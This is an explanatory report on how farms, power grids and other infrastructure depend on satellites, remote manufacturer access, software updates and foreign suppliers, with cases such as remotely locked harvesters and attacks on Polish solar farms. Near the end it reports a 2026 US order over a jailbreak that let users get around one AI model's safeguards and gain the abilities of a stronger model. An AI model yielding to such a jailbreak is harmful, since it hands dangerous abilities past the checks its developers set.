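A hypothetical Illinois farm with a 40-foot-wide planter sows about 21.2 acres an hour, so four lost hours leave roughly 85 acres unplanted. Corn sown that week should produce 98% of its potential yield, but corn sown three weeks later should produce only 74%. On land that could yield 203 bushels an acre, the difference is 48.7 bushels an acre. If the farm sows the missed acres three weeks later, it loses about 4,130 bushels, worth about $16,500 at $4 each.

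Losing four hours could delay planting on 85 acres by three weeks if the farmer has no spare time. The farmer could sow the missed acres the next morning, but that would push other fields back, and 85 acres somewhere on the farm would still be planted last. A farm with a free afternoon later that week would lose almost nothing because, in terms of the dependence formula, its buffer is longer than the outage. That spring, rain had used up much of the buffer. Illinois farmers had planted 42% of their corn by 12 May, compared with a long-run average of 69%.

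Estimates for the 12 Midwestern states run from $69.6 million to $1.7 billion. The top estimate is 24 times the bottom one because it is based on a yield penalty six times as large, three times as many affected farms and a planter a third wider. Nobody knows how many farms used the vulnerable correction systems, so the researchers tried 25% and 75%. The widely reported loss of more than $500 million is the estimate for the lower share of farms, the wider planter and the longest delay.

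The study's longest planting delay looks too pessimistic for a typical farm. Corn planting had returned to its long-run average by 26 May, before the week in which the worst case assumes farmers planted the missing acres. Yield figures from the University of Illinois give a penalty of 10% instead of 24% for planting at the end of May, though they ignore the shorter time left for harvesting. With a 10% penalty, the Illinois farm would lose about $6,900. MPR News gives an average loss of $17,000 for affected farms in the High Plains, but that is about the study's highest figure for Illinois. The same assumptions give losses of roughly $10,300 to $14,700 in Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas.

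All these losses are estimates from a model. The researchers didn't compare harvests between farms that stopped and farms that didn't, and they acknowledge that many farms kept planting without delay. The $565 million case works out at about 1.6 bushels for each of America's 90.6 million acres of corn, or less than 1% of the crop. Even the worst case is about 4.7 bushels per acre, or less than 3%. A few hours without guidance could therefore be expensive for individual farmers but have little effect on the total food supply.

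A longer failure could do far more harm, because losses grow once farms run out of good planting days. An earlier study, also cited by Griffin and colleagues, estimated lost revenue at $8.5 billion if satellite navigation failed during corn planting, and at $15 billion across six crops. Warnings would help only a little, since most farms already plant as fast as they can at that time of year. By June 2026, farms had made no widespread upgrades to prevent a repeat, according to MPR News.

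None of this was an AI failure. Ordinary guidance compares the tractor's position with a planned line and steers to correct any difference, which requires no learned model. AI might make farms less vulnerable to solar storms. A tractor with cameras and a model trained to recognise crop rows could steer without satellites, although a planter on bare soil would have fewer rows to recognise.

### Animals and greenhouses have much shorter buffers

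Large, closed chicken and pig barns rely on fans to remove the heat and moisture that the animals give off. If the fans fail, the animals may die within hours, while a field of corn can go a few days before equipment is repaired.

Suppose a barn holds 20,000 grown chickens and each one warms the air at a rate of 10 watts, or 200 kilowatts in total. The barn contains about 10 tonnes of air, which takes roughly 10,000 kilojoules to warm by 1°C. If every fan stopped and no air escaped, the temperature would at first rise at this rate:

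200 kilowatts / 10,000 kilojoules per °C = 0.02°C per second

At 1.2°C a minute, the air in a chicken barn would warm by 10°C in just over eight minutes. A real barn would warm more slowly because the walls and floor would absorb some of the heat. But the air would also become humid, and chickens cool themselves by panting, which works badly in humid air. On a hot day, many could die within an hour.

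Farmers have known about this danger for decades, and their main protections don't use AI. A separate thermostat can run the fans if the main controller fails, a generator can power them during a blackout, and an alarm can call the farmer. On some barns, the side curtains drop open automatically when the power goes off.

Simple devices such as thermostats largely determine whether a poultry farm depends on AI. Suppose an AI controller sets fan speeds to save electricity. If it crashes and a thermostat takes over, the farmer pays a bigger electricity bill. Without a thermostat, the crash could kill the whole flock. The thermostat would also need to override a controller that was still running but had set a dangerous temperature.

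Farms have a little more time when a milking robot fails. Cows walk into the robot when they want milking, usually two or three times a day, and it finds the teats with lasers or cameras. A cow that misses one milking is uncomfortable, and after a day or so the risk of infection rises. On some robots, a worker can guide the arm by hand if only the teat-finding system fails. If the whole machine fails, the farm needs other equipment and people to use it. A farm with 180 cows, where each worker can milk ten an hour with portable equipment, would need 36 hours of work a day to milk every cow twice. A family that bought robots because it couldn't find staff would struggle to keep that up for long.

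How long a greenhouse can go without working controls depends on the weather. On a sunny day, a greenhouse with its vents shut can overheat in less than an hour, and a heating failure on a freezing night can ruin tomatoes before morning. Many greenhouse plants also grow in small blocks of artificial material that hold little water, so they can wilt within hours if the watering stops. The control computer usually follows temperatures and watering times that the grower has entered, but some newer systems use a learned model to choose those settings. If the model stopped, the grower could enter last week's settings and would probably lose some yield or use more gas. The grower would have to act the same day if the computer, pumps or power failed.

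Confined animals and greenhouse crops can therefore go only a very short time without ventilation, heat or water, but much longer without AI, as long as a simpler controller can take over automatically.

### Losing electricity, fuel and fertiliser

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen to crops if the whole world lost its electricity and most of its industry. A nuclear war, an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyber-attack or a very deadly pandemic might cause this. The study covers corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat.

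They divided the world into small squares and looked at how yields varied with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Their statistical model has this form:

ln(expected yield) = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + … + βpxp

Each x is an input, such as kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and each β measures how strongly yields rise or fall with that input. Because the left side is a logarithm, each input multiplies the yield instead of adding a fixed amount to it. The researchers fitted the model to 80% of the squares and checked it on the other 20%. They then set the inputs to what farmers would still have after the disaster.

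In the first year, farmers lose irrigation that needs electric pumps and have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. Their machines keep running, because the world's diesel stocks would cover a year of farm work. From the second year, farmers have no diesel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticides and rely on cattle for ploughing and manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
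|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most in the places that use the most machinery and chemicals. Once stocks run out, they fall by almost 48% in North America and by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. In Africa, yields fall by about 26% on average over the two periods and differ little between them, because many farmers there now use few of these inputs.

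Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger. They had no suitable data on seeds. Breeders developed many modern varieties for farms with plenty of fertiliser and pesticides, so these varieties are more likely than traditional local ones to fail without those chemicals. Farmers would also have to relearn how to work without machines. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a fall of 60%.

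The model also predicts yield per hectare on the assumption that people could still farm all the land, which would take an enormous number of workers and trained cattle. That may be why its results are so much milder than Cotra's guess that output would fall by well over 90% without machines. Some of the individual effects look doubtful too. For example, the model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which the researchers suspect comes from poor data. Farms with machinery also tend to differ from other farms in ways the model doesn't include, so it can't show exactly how much of the difference in yield is due to the machinery.

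World food reserves last only about four to seven months, so a fall of 35 to 48% lasting several years could cause mass starvation. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) is more hopeful, concluding that methods without industry could produce enough food for everyone several times over. People would have to adopt those methods before the reserves ran out, and still be able to distribute the food.

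The model has no variable for software or AI. It also assumes that a tractor with fuel can do its job, but in May 2024 some planters couldn't, even with fuel. The model is still useful for comparison because it estimates how much yields might fall if farms lost the things they depend on most.

### How much food would the world lose without AI?

A rough estimate for AI has to imagine that every learned model used in farming stops for one season, while the electricity, satellites, ordinary software and machines keep working:

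share of food lost = share of food grown with that AI × share of that output lost without it

No survey gives either number for the whole world, so the figures below are guesses. The shares of food in the first column are meant to be high estimates for 2026.

| Use of AI | Share of world food that relies on it | Output lost without it | Share of world food lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-guided spraying and weeding | 5% | 3% | 0.15% |
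| Advice on seed, fertiliser and timing | 10% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Milking robots and animal monitoring | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Climate control in barns and greenhouses | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Total | | | 0.43% |

The 3% for sprayers allows for some farmers not getting enough herbicide in time. The 10% for climate control is based on the assumption that fallbacks work on most farms but some farms lose everything. The 1% for advice is roughly the lower end of what satellite guidance added when it was new.

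A loss of 0.43% of a year's food would be about a day and a half's supply, which the world's reserves could easily cover. It is around one-hundredth of the fall that Moersdorf and colleagues predict once stocks of fuel and fertiliser run out. Even if AI were five times as common as assumed in the table, the loss would be only about 2%. The harm would be uneven, since a dairy farmer who couldn't milk might go out of business, while most of the world's rice growers would notice no difference.

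The estimate excludes disruptions to food delivery and assumes that farm machines still work. If a manufacturer locked its tractors remotely, farmers would lose the use of the tractors as well as the AI model.

The result would also change if farms reorganised around AI as they did around satellite guidance. Suppose half the world's food came from farms using driverless machines with no seat or steering wheel. Suppose also that losing the machines' AI models for a season cut output on those farms by 20%, even after farmers brought back every old tractor they could find. The world would then lose 10% of its food, or more than a month's supply.

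## Who can switch off vehicles, inverters and farm machines from a distance?

The manufacturer can usually switch off these machines remotely, and sometimes a dealer, an installer or a hacker can too. Many machines stay connected to their maker after they are sold. The known deliberate shutdowns involved few machines. The danger is greater for solar power, because several companies each have remote access to more generating capacity than Europe's grid could safely lose at once.

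Very little of this remote control requires AI. A command to stop a tractor works the same way whether or not the tractor contains a learned model. But makers usually update AI controllers through the same channels that carry such commands, so a farm that relied on an AI controller would also depend on whoever could change or withdraw it.

### How a maker keeps control after a sale

To be switched off from a distance, a machine must be able to receive messages, usually through a SIM card or the owner's wi-fi. The rest of its design determines what the maker can do over that connection.

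| Means of control | How it works | Can it stop the machine? | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | The owner sees data and changes settings through the maker's servers | Usually not, but the owner loses remote monitoring and scheduling | The machine normally keeps its last settings |
| Remote command | A server tells the machine to start, stop or change its output | Yes, within seconds | The command can't arrive |
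| Software update | New code replaces the old code | Yes, or it can make the machine work less well | New updates can't arrive, but installed ones stay |
| Licence check | The machine checks a date, place, part or permission against what the maker allows | Yes, or it can remove some features | Some checks run without a network; others may fail for lack of one |

Careful makers sign their updates. They use a secret key to calculate a signature from the new code, and the machine rejects the update if the signature doesn't match the code. This stops strangers from installing their own code, but it doesn't protect the owner from the maker, from a government that can give the maker orders, or from anyone who steals the key.

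Losing a remote connection often does no immediate harm. After hackers attacked the wind-turbine maker Nordex in March 2022, the company cut its remote connections to wind farms. The turbines kept running because other companies operated them, according to *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the solar industry association SolarPower Europe.

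### Machines that somebody stopped on purpose

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some ended up in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. A local contact told CNN that the combine harvesters wouldn't turn on when they got there, because somebody had locked them remotely.

CNN didn't name the contact or say who had sent the lock. The trade magazine Farm Equipment says the dealer, Agrotek, sent it. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reports that Väderstad, a Swedish machinery maker, also said, in comments on the dealer's Facebook posts, that there was a remote lock. The lock therefore seems fairly well established, but how long it lasted is unclear. CNN's contact said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it.

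The lock that lets a dealer disable stolen harvesters, a use few people would object to, would also work on a harvester that a farmer had paid for. This is why some critics of Deere worry that the company could disable machines for any reason.

In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working for some paying customers in the United States, and their screens displayed a message to contact a dealer. Deye builds inverters for an American company, Sol-Ark, to sell, but the ones that stopped carried Deye's own brand, and other sellers had imported them without permission.

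Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only a few inverters had shown the message and that it had not controlled any of them remotely. It said the inverters regularly check their authorisation, and that this check had failed automatically. It gave safety as the reason, since the models lacked the certification American utilities require. Sol-Ark said it had no control over what Deye did, and offered the affected households a possible solution.

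BornCity's blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* collects reports of similar shutdowns in Canada, Panama and elsewhere. A reader with a house in Costa Rica wrote that he had gone 16 days without power or water before Deye sent him an unlocking code. Nobody seems to have verified his account. The blogger took Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye inverters without an internet connection kept working.

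If that is right, Deye's distinction between a remote command and an automatic check matters little to the owner, because in either case the inverter depended on someone else's computer to keep working. Deye has acknowledged building the check into the inverters, but outsiders haven't established whether an employee deliberately made it fail that week.

A third case did not involve a network. In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag wouldn't start after an independent workshop had serviced them for a regional railway. The workshop hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the trains' software. In December 2023, the group said it had found code that disabled a train if it spent about ten days at certain workshops run by Newag's competitors. On some trains, an undocumented series of button presses in the cab removed the lock.

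Newag denies that it installed the locks and has sued the researchers. Their analysis is good evidence that the trains contained the code, but who wrote it remains in dispute. Disconnecting the trains from outside networks wouldn't have helped, because each one could work out its position from satellite signals and apply the rule by itself.

### A faulty update and a hostile one

In October 2025, Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, sent a faulty over-the-air update to some Wrangler hybrids. The cars seemed fine at first, but some then lost power while being driven, in a few cases on motorways. Stellantis withdrew the update and sent a corrected one.

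The update stopped the cars by accident, but the mistake showed that updating one part of a vehicle could cut the power to its wheels. Like the CrowdStrike update, this one reached customers before the company noticed the fault.

Two months later, on 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland during snowstorms and freezing weather. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, they entered through remote-maintenance devices, which accepted a password with no second check. Much of the equipment inside still had its factory-set passwords. The attackers installed a corrupted version of the software, which couldn't run, on many of the controllers that connect each farm to the local grid company.

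The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. It calculates that Poland's grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. So the attack showed that outsiders could disable remote control at many sites in one day, but not that they could cause a blackout.

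Some of the damaged controllers could check an update's signature, but nobody had switched that check on. The attackers might have got past it anyway, through a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed.

On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe computers at a power station that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) reported that they had also targeted a second heat and power plant through a private mobile network in the same month as these attacks, so keeping equipment off the public internet is evidently not enough to protect it.

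CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group.

### Access that nobody is known to have misused

In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who take equipment apart had found communication devices, including mobile radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries whose product documents didn't list them. The report relied on two unnamed people, who wouldn't identify the makers or say how many devices the experts had found. A hidden radio could bypass the owner's firewall. But an unlisted part doesn't prove that anyone plans to use it, and nobody has published evidence that one of these radios ever switched anything off.

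The evidence about Chinese-made buses in Norway is much better. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. It tested them inside a mountain to isolate them, and published the results in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

Yutong could reach the bus's control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card, to diagnose faults and update software. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus. The cameras weren't connected to the internet, so they couldn't send pictures. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), Ruter noted that nobody had made much effort to conceal the access, so it didn't look like a secret back door.

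Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it updates buses only with the operator's approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not driving. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's test, though Yutong may be describing what it normally does, whereas Ruter was examining what the connection would allow. The test proved that Yutong had access, but nobody has shown that it ever used it to stop a bus.

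### How much solar power could one maker switch off?

The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, describes the inverter as the brain of a solar or battery installation. On small systems, such as those on house and shop roofs, the maker normally has full access. Installers and companies that pool customers' power may also have access, as may some smart-home apps. At sites above 1 MW, the operator usually controls access, and the maker loses direct control once the site is running.

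SolarPower Europe estimates how much inverter capacity each manufacturer might be able to control remotely. Huawei shipped inverters with a total capacity of 114 GW to Europe from 2015 to 2023, about a third of all shipments. DNV assumed that 70% of small systems are online, although it thinks the true figure is above 90%. If Huawei could access 70% of all its inverters there, it could control about 80 GW.

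In 2023, the continental European grid lost 2.66 GW when two French nuclear plants disconnected together, and its frequency, normally 50 Hz, fell only to about 49.88 Hz. The grid keeps enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of about 3 GW. Huawei could apparently access about 27 times that much capacity remotely.

This comparison exaggerates the danger, because solar panels rarely produce their full output and makers usually can't control the largest sites directly. About 65% of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs. The last column of the table below includes only 65% of each maker's online inverters and assumes a bright day when panels across Europe produce 40% of their maximum.

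| Maker | Shipped to Europe, 2015–23 | If 70% are online | Rooftop output on a bright day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | 114 GW | 80 GW | 21 GW |
| Sungrow (China) | 54 GW | 38 GW | 10 GW |
| SMA (Germany) | 30 GW | 21 GW | 5.5 GW |
| SolarEdge (Israel) | 25 GW | 18 GW | 4.6 GW |
| GoodWe (China) | 17 GW | 12 GW | 3.1 GW |
| Fronius (Austria) | 17 GW | 12 GW | 3.1 GW |

These figures are rough because some makers sell mostly to households and others mostly to large solar farms. But all six are above 3 GW, and three of the companies aren't Chinese. A hacker who took over SMA's servers could do much the same damage as one who took over Sungrow's.

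A loss of 21 GW would be about eight times the French loss. If the frequency fell in proportion, it would drop to about 49.1 Hz, close to the 49 Hz at which continental grids start cutting off customers. It would probably fall further, because the fast reserves would cover only the first 3 GW. At night, the same command would remove no solar power, although it could still affect batteries.

In DNV's simulations, Europe's grid was quite resilient to losing a lot of generation. Voltage was a greater concern. If somebody made many inverters switch at once between absorbing and producing reactive power, the voltage could swing fast enough to make other plants disconnect. Voltage problems, not a shortage of power, also brought down the Iberian grid in 2025. DNV left the details out of the public version because they are sensitive, so outside engineers can't check them.

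Nobody has publicly shown that a manufacturer could stop its whole fleet at once. Different models run different software, and some manufacturers restrict what their own staff can do. DNV deliberately made the worst-case assumption that anyone with remote access to a site can change anything on it, partly because its own inspections often found poor access controls and default passwords.

Outsiders have come close to gaining access on this scale. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, describes flaws in online platforms run by Deye and Solarman, and estimates that they exposed 195 GW of solar capacity, or 20% of the world's solar output. Bitdefender's comparison of this capacity with the electricity use of the entire United States is wrong, because the country uses more than twice that much on average. The flaws were reportedly fixed by July 2024.

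### Restricting suppliers

Governments can ban equipment from certain suppliers. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a rule against cars with Chinese or Russian technology for communication or automated driving. The ban applies to software from the 2027 model year and to communication hardware from the 2030 model year. The original rule left out heavy lorries and buses, so it wouldn't have covered a bus like the one in Oslo.

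Inverters followed on 28 July 2026, when America's communications regulator, the FCC (2026), stopped authorising new foreign-made models. It cited a finding by national security agencies that foreign companies might be able to turn the inverters off. The ban depended on the factory's location, whoever owned it, so it applied to allies as well as China. The FCC took the same step with foreign-made advanced robots, which somebody might take control of remotely.

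Three weeks later, the FCC (2026) narrowed the rule to inverters that work alongside the public grid and have, or can take, a remote communication component. An off-grid inverter, such as one in an isolated cabin, can fail without affecting anyone else. Models that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit are also exempt.

The European Union has so far chosen to restrict funding for certain foreign inverters instead of banning them. Under guidance from April 2026, EU-funded projects can't use inverters from suppliers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including the equipment that connects batteries (ESS News, *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson cited the risk that foreign actors would disrupt critical infrastructure (Clark and Martuscelli, *Commission blocks EU funding for Huawei solar tech*, 2026).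 The requirements take effect in November 2026 for projects connected to the grid and in April 2027 for others (S&P Global, *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy*, 2026).

The Commission has also proposed a broader law on high-risk suppliers in 18 critical sectors. PV Tech's *EU's revised cybersecurity law targets 'high risk' suppliers* notes that the proposal does not mention China and the Commission's press statement describes compulsory measures only for telecommunications.

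The cost of replacing Chinese suppliers is uncertain. *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* (Abnett, Twidale and Chestney) reports that the funding ban could affect more than a fifth of the EU's new solar capacity. The Commission expects a change of supplier to add less than 2% to a project's cost, according to AllMind AI's news summary *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*. That estimate could be right for a single project but too low for the whole market, because 78% of the inverters shipped worldwide in 2023 came from China, and some projects would have to wait if they all needed a different supplier in the same year.

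These measures also leave existing equipment in place. Europe had about 337 GW of solar power in 2024, and a rule about new projects doesn't reduce how much of that capacity manufacturers can already access remotely.

### Restricting access

Since May 2025, Lithuania has barred companies from countries it considers hostile, including China, from remotely controlling new solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kW. Existing sites had another year to comply. Owners can keep Chinese inverters but must use an approved third party for remote maintenance and updates, presumably at their own expense. The threshold exempts most houses, which would matter in a larger country, where 300,000 homes with 10 kW each would add up to 3 GW.

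SolarPower Europe wants a similar limit for the whole EU. Companies based outside the EU and other trusted countries would need approval to control large numbers of small devices, whether through direct commands or updates. China doesn't allow remote control of devices on its own grid, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*.

Local control can help against a domestic maker, or against a hacker who uses a trusted company's servers, while a limit based on location doesn't. Ruter is building firewalls for its Yutong buses, which is fairly easy because only one connection leads to their critical systems. Ruter can cut that connection, or delay incoming updates and inspect them before they reach the bus. It expects this to become harder as makers connect more of a vehicle's systems to one another for driver assistance and automated driving.

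Deere's software licence doesn't let farmers or independent mechanics modify the software on its machines. Deere and other manufacturers argue that such restrictions keep hackers out. Colorado's 2023 right-to-repair law requires makers of farm equipment to give owners and independent mechanics the manuals, parts and software tools they need for repairs.

A right-to-repair law can shorten the time it takes to replace a part when a machine won't start because it doesn't recognise the new one. In a case like Newag's, access to the right software might have let the workshop get the trains moving without hiring researchers. But a right to repair doesn't necessarily include a right to disconnect the machine from its maker, so a maker that obeyed the law might still be able to stop the machine remotely.

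### Why not simply disconnect everything?

The channel that can disable a machine remotely also delivers its security fixes. When Deye found flaws in the wi-fi software of its small inverters, it offered to have its staff install the fix remotely, according to a company notice. The VDL bus in Ruter's test was safe from remote interference because it couldn't receive updates over the air, but a mechanic would have to visit every bus to fix a dangerous software flaw.

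Repairing each machine in person may be manageable for a few hundred buses, but not for household equipment. If a manufacturer had to fix a security flaw in a million home inverters and each visit took an hour, about 600 technicians would need a year to do it, and attackers could use the flaw in the meantime. An online update could reach most of the inverters overnight.

The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued on the same day as the American inverter ban, lets already authorised foreign-made inverters and robots go on receiving updates until at least January 2029. Without the waiver, the ban would have blocked security repairs too. Makers that the government considers a risk therefore keep their update channels for now, because leaving old flaws in place would also be risky.

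Staged releases, which CrowdStrike adopted after its faulty update, can reduce the danger. If an update reaches only 1% of an 80 GW fleet on the first day, a fault can remove at most 0.8 GW, which the European grid can survive. But a maker that means harm could skip the stages, so someone else would have to enforce them. A local company could hold each update, test it on a few machines and then pass it on. Holding updates for a week would give the company time to notice a bad one, but it would also delay security fixes by a week.

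## Which states and companies gain power when others depend on AI-run infrastructure?

The United States and China gain the most, because their companies supply much of the world's AI chips, cloud computing, AI models and connected equipment. The companies also gain power, because they can raise prices, change terms or refuse customers. The clearest examples so far involve payment networks and office software, but an American government order in June 2026 also led to two leading AI models going offline.

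### How a network gives a state power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can coerce other countries through a network that private companies built. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A few nodes, called hubs, usually end up with far more ties than the rest.

Hubs form partly because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has many connections. Many services also become more useful as more people join, and firms at the centre of a network learn faster because they see more of what happens in it. Once nearly everyone uses a hub, a user who finds something better may be unable to leave unless the others do too. Keohane and Nye expected these imbalances to shrink over time as other hubs grew, but Farrell and Newman think they tend to get worse.

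A hub can give a state two kinds of power, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is the ability to watch what passes through the hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every cell. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off.

To spy through a hub or use it as a chokepoint, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that allow it to act. Farrell and Newman found that the United States had used its internet companies for spying but not as chokepoints. It had no suitable law for making those companies exclude other countries, and several presidents had thought an open internet served American interests.

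Their main example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

In 1992, an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the data with subpoenas. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made it hard to refuse again. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, including Iran's central bank. Regaining access became one of Iran's priorities in the negotiations over its nuclear programme. Other sanctions were hurting Iran at the same time, so it's hard to say how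 much the loss of SWIFT contributed.

Farrell and Newman expected this chokepoint to work only if America and Europe agreed, since SWIFT is based near Brussels. But in 2018, after the United States threatened it with sanctions, SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks again, even though the EU objected. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Evidently, the country where a hub is headquartered isn't the only one with authority over it, and a government that can punish the company elsewhere may also be able to control it.

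### Other countries have chokepoints too

In their 2025 essay *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman argue that the United States used chokepoints largely unopposed for over two decades but now faces countries that have chokepoints of their own. China's main one is rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets of many motors and wind turbines. In June 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market", according to Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*.

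Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs something close to a monopoly to create a chokepoint, not just the lead in a market. The American company Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar.

In Emerson's terms, China and the United States each have power over the other, so each has a reason to hesitate before using it. Smaller countries may depend on both. A battery owner in Europe could use an American company's model to decide when to sell power and a Chinese company's inverter to deliver it.

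### Where are the hubs in AI-run infrastructure?

| Possible hub | Who has legal authority | What happens if access ends | How easily users could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Mainly the United States, which controls exports, and Taiwan, where most of the factories are | Installed chips keep working for years, but the user can't expand | Hard, because there are few good alternatives |
| Cloud data centres | The country where the building stands and the provider's home country | Software that runs there stops at once | Slowly, unless a copy is ready elsewhere |
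| AI model providers | Mostly the United States and China | A model on the provider's computers stops; a downloaded one keeps running | Quickly for office work, more slowly if the model controls equipment |
| Equipment makers' control platforms | The maker's home country and the countries where it sells | The owner may lose monitoring, updates or the use of the machine | Hard until it is time to replace the equipment |

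In a hypothetical case, a Spanish port uses an American company's AI model to decide where to put each container. The model runs in the company's data centre, and only a handful of companies sell one as good. The American government has authority over the company, and export controls might allow it to restrict foreign customers' access to the model. So both of Farrell and Newman's conditions could hold.

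The port's requests to the model might also reveal what cargo was arriving and where it was going next. Storing the data in Spain wouldn't necessarily keep it from the American government. TechRadar's *Your data is in Europe. Your technology still isn’t sovereign* points out that under the US CLOUD Act, American technology companies may have to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad.

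The longer the port would need to replace the model, the more leverage a cut-off would create. Suppose the port can operate without the model for two days, then loses €1 million a day, and needs 30 days to install and test a substitute. The dependence formula gives a loss of €1 million × (30 − 2), or €28 million. If the port had already tested an open model (one that anyone can download and run) on its own computers and could switch to it within a day, it would lose nothing.

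Much of today's AI in infrastructure gives outsiders little leverage, because a utility can run a small forecasting model on its own servers.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner backed by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU had imposed sanctions on the refinery on 18 July in response to Russia's war in Ukraine. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global.

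Nayara's employees lost Outlook and Teams, which they used for email and meetings, when Microsoft suspended its services to the company, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. In a statement quoted in PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara said that Microsoft had also restricted Nayara's access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for. It accused Microsoft of acting on its own interpretation of the European sanctions. While it sued, Nayara arranged temporary communications through Rediff, an Indian internet company.

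Microsoft restored Nayara's services two days after suspending them and before the court hearing, according to Rediff (2025). The court recorded only that the immediate complaint had been resolved, and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. It therefore apparently didn't rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services, although Nayara said the court had decided in its favour. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was still in talks with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

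Nayara also had to scale back its refinery. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions, so the lost software doesn't seem to have been the reason. If so, limited shipping and storage put more pressure on Nayara than the loss of email did.

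The case involved no AI, but it shows how a cut-off can cross borders. Microsoft had reason to avoid breaking EU sanctions because it does a lot of business in Europe, even though the EU doesn't govern American software companies or Indian refineries. Microsoft also does business in India, which gave an Indian court some influence over the company.

### The shutdown of two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without government permission. The order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and therefore some of Anthropic's own employees. The order didn't require a complete shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes,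 but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards that restrict what a model will do. Mythos is very good at exploiting security flaws, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards. The government said the jailbreak gave Fable's users abilities like those of Mythos. Amazon discovered the jailbreak, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic answered that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

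The government eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had by then promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models.

The order's stated purpose was security, and nobody seems to have used it to demand anything from another country. Foreign customers still lost access to Fable because of a decision in Washington. The harm was probably limited, because the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models and few businesses would have had time to reorganise around Fable, which Anthropic had released only that month.

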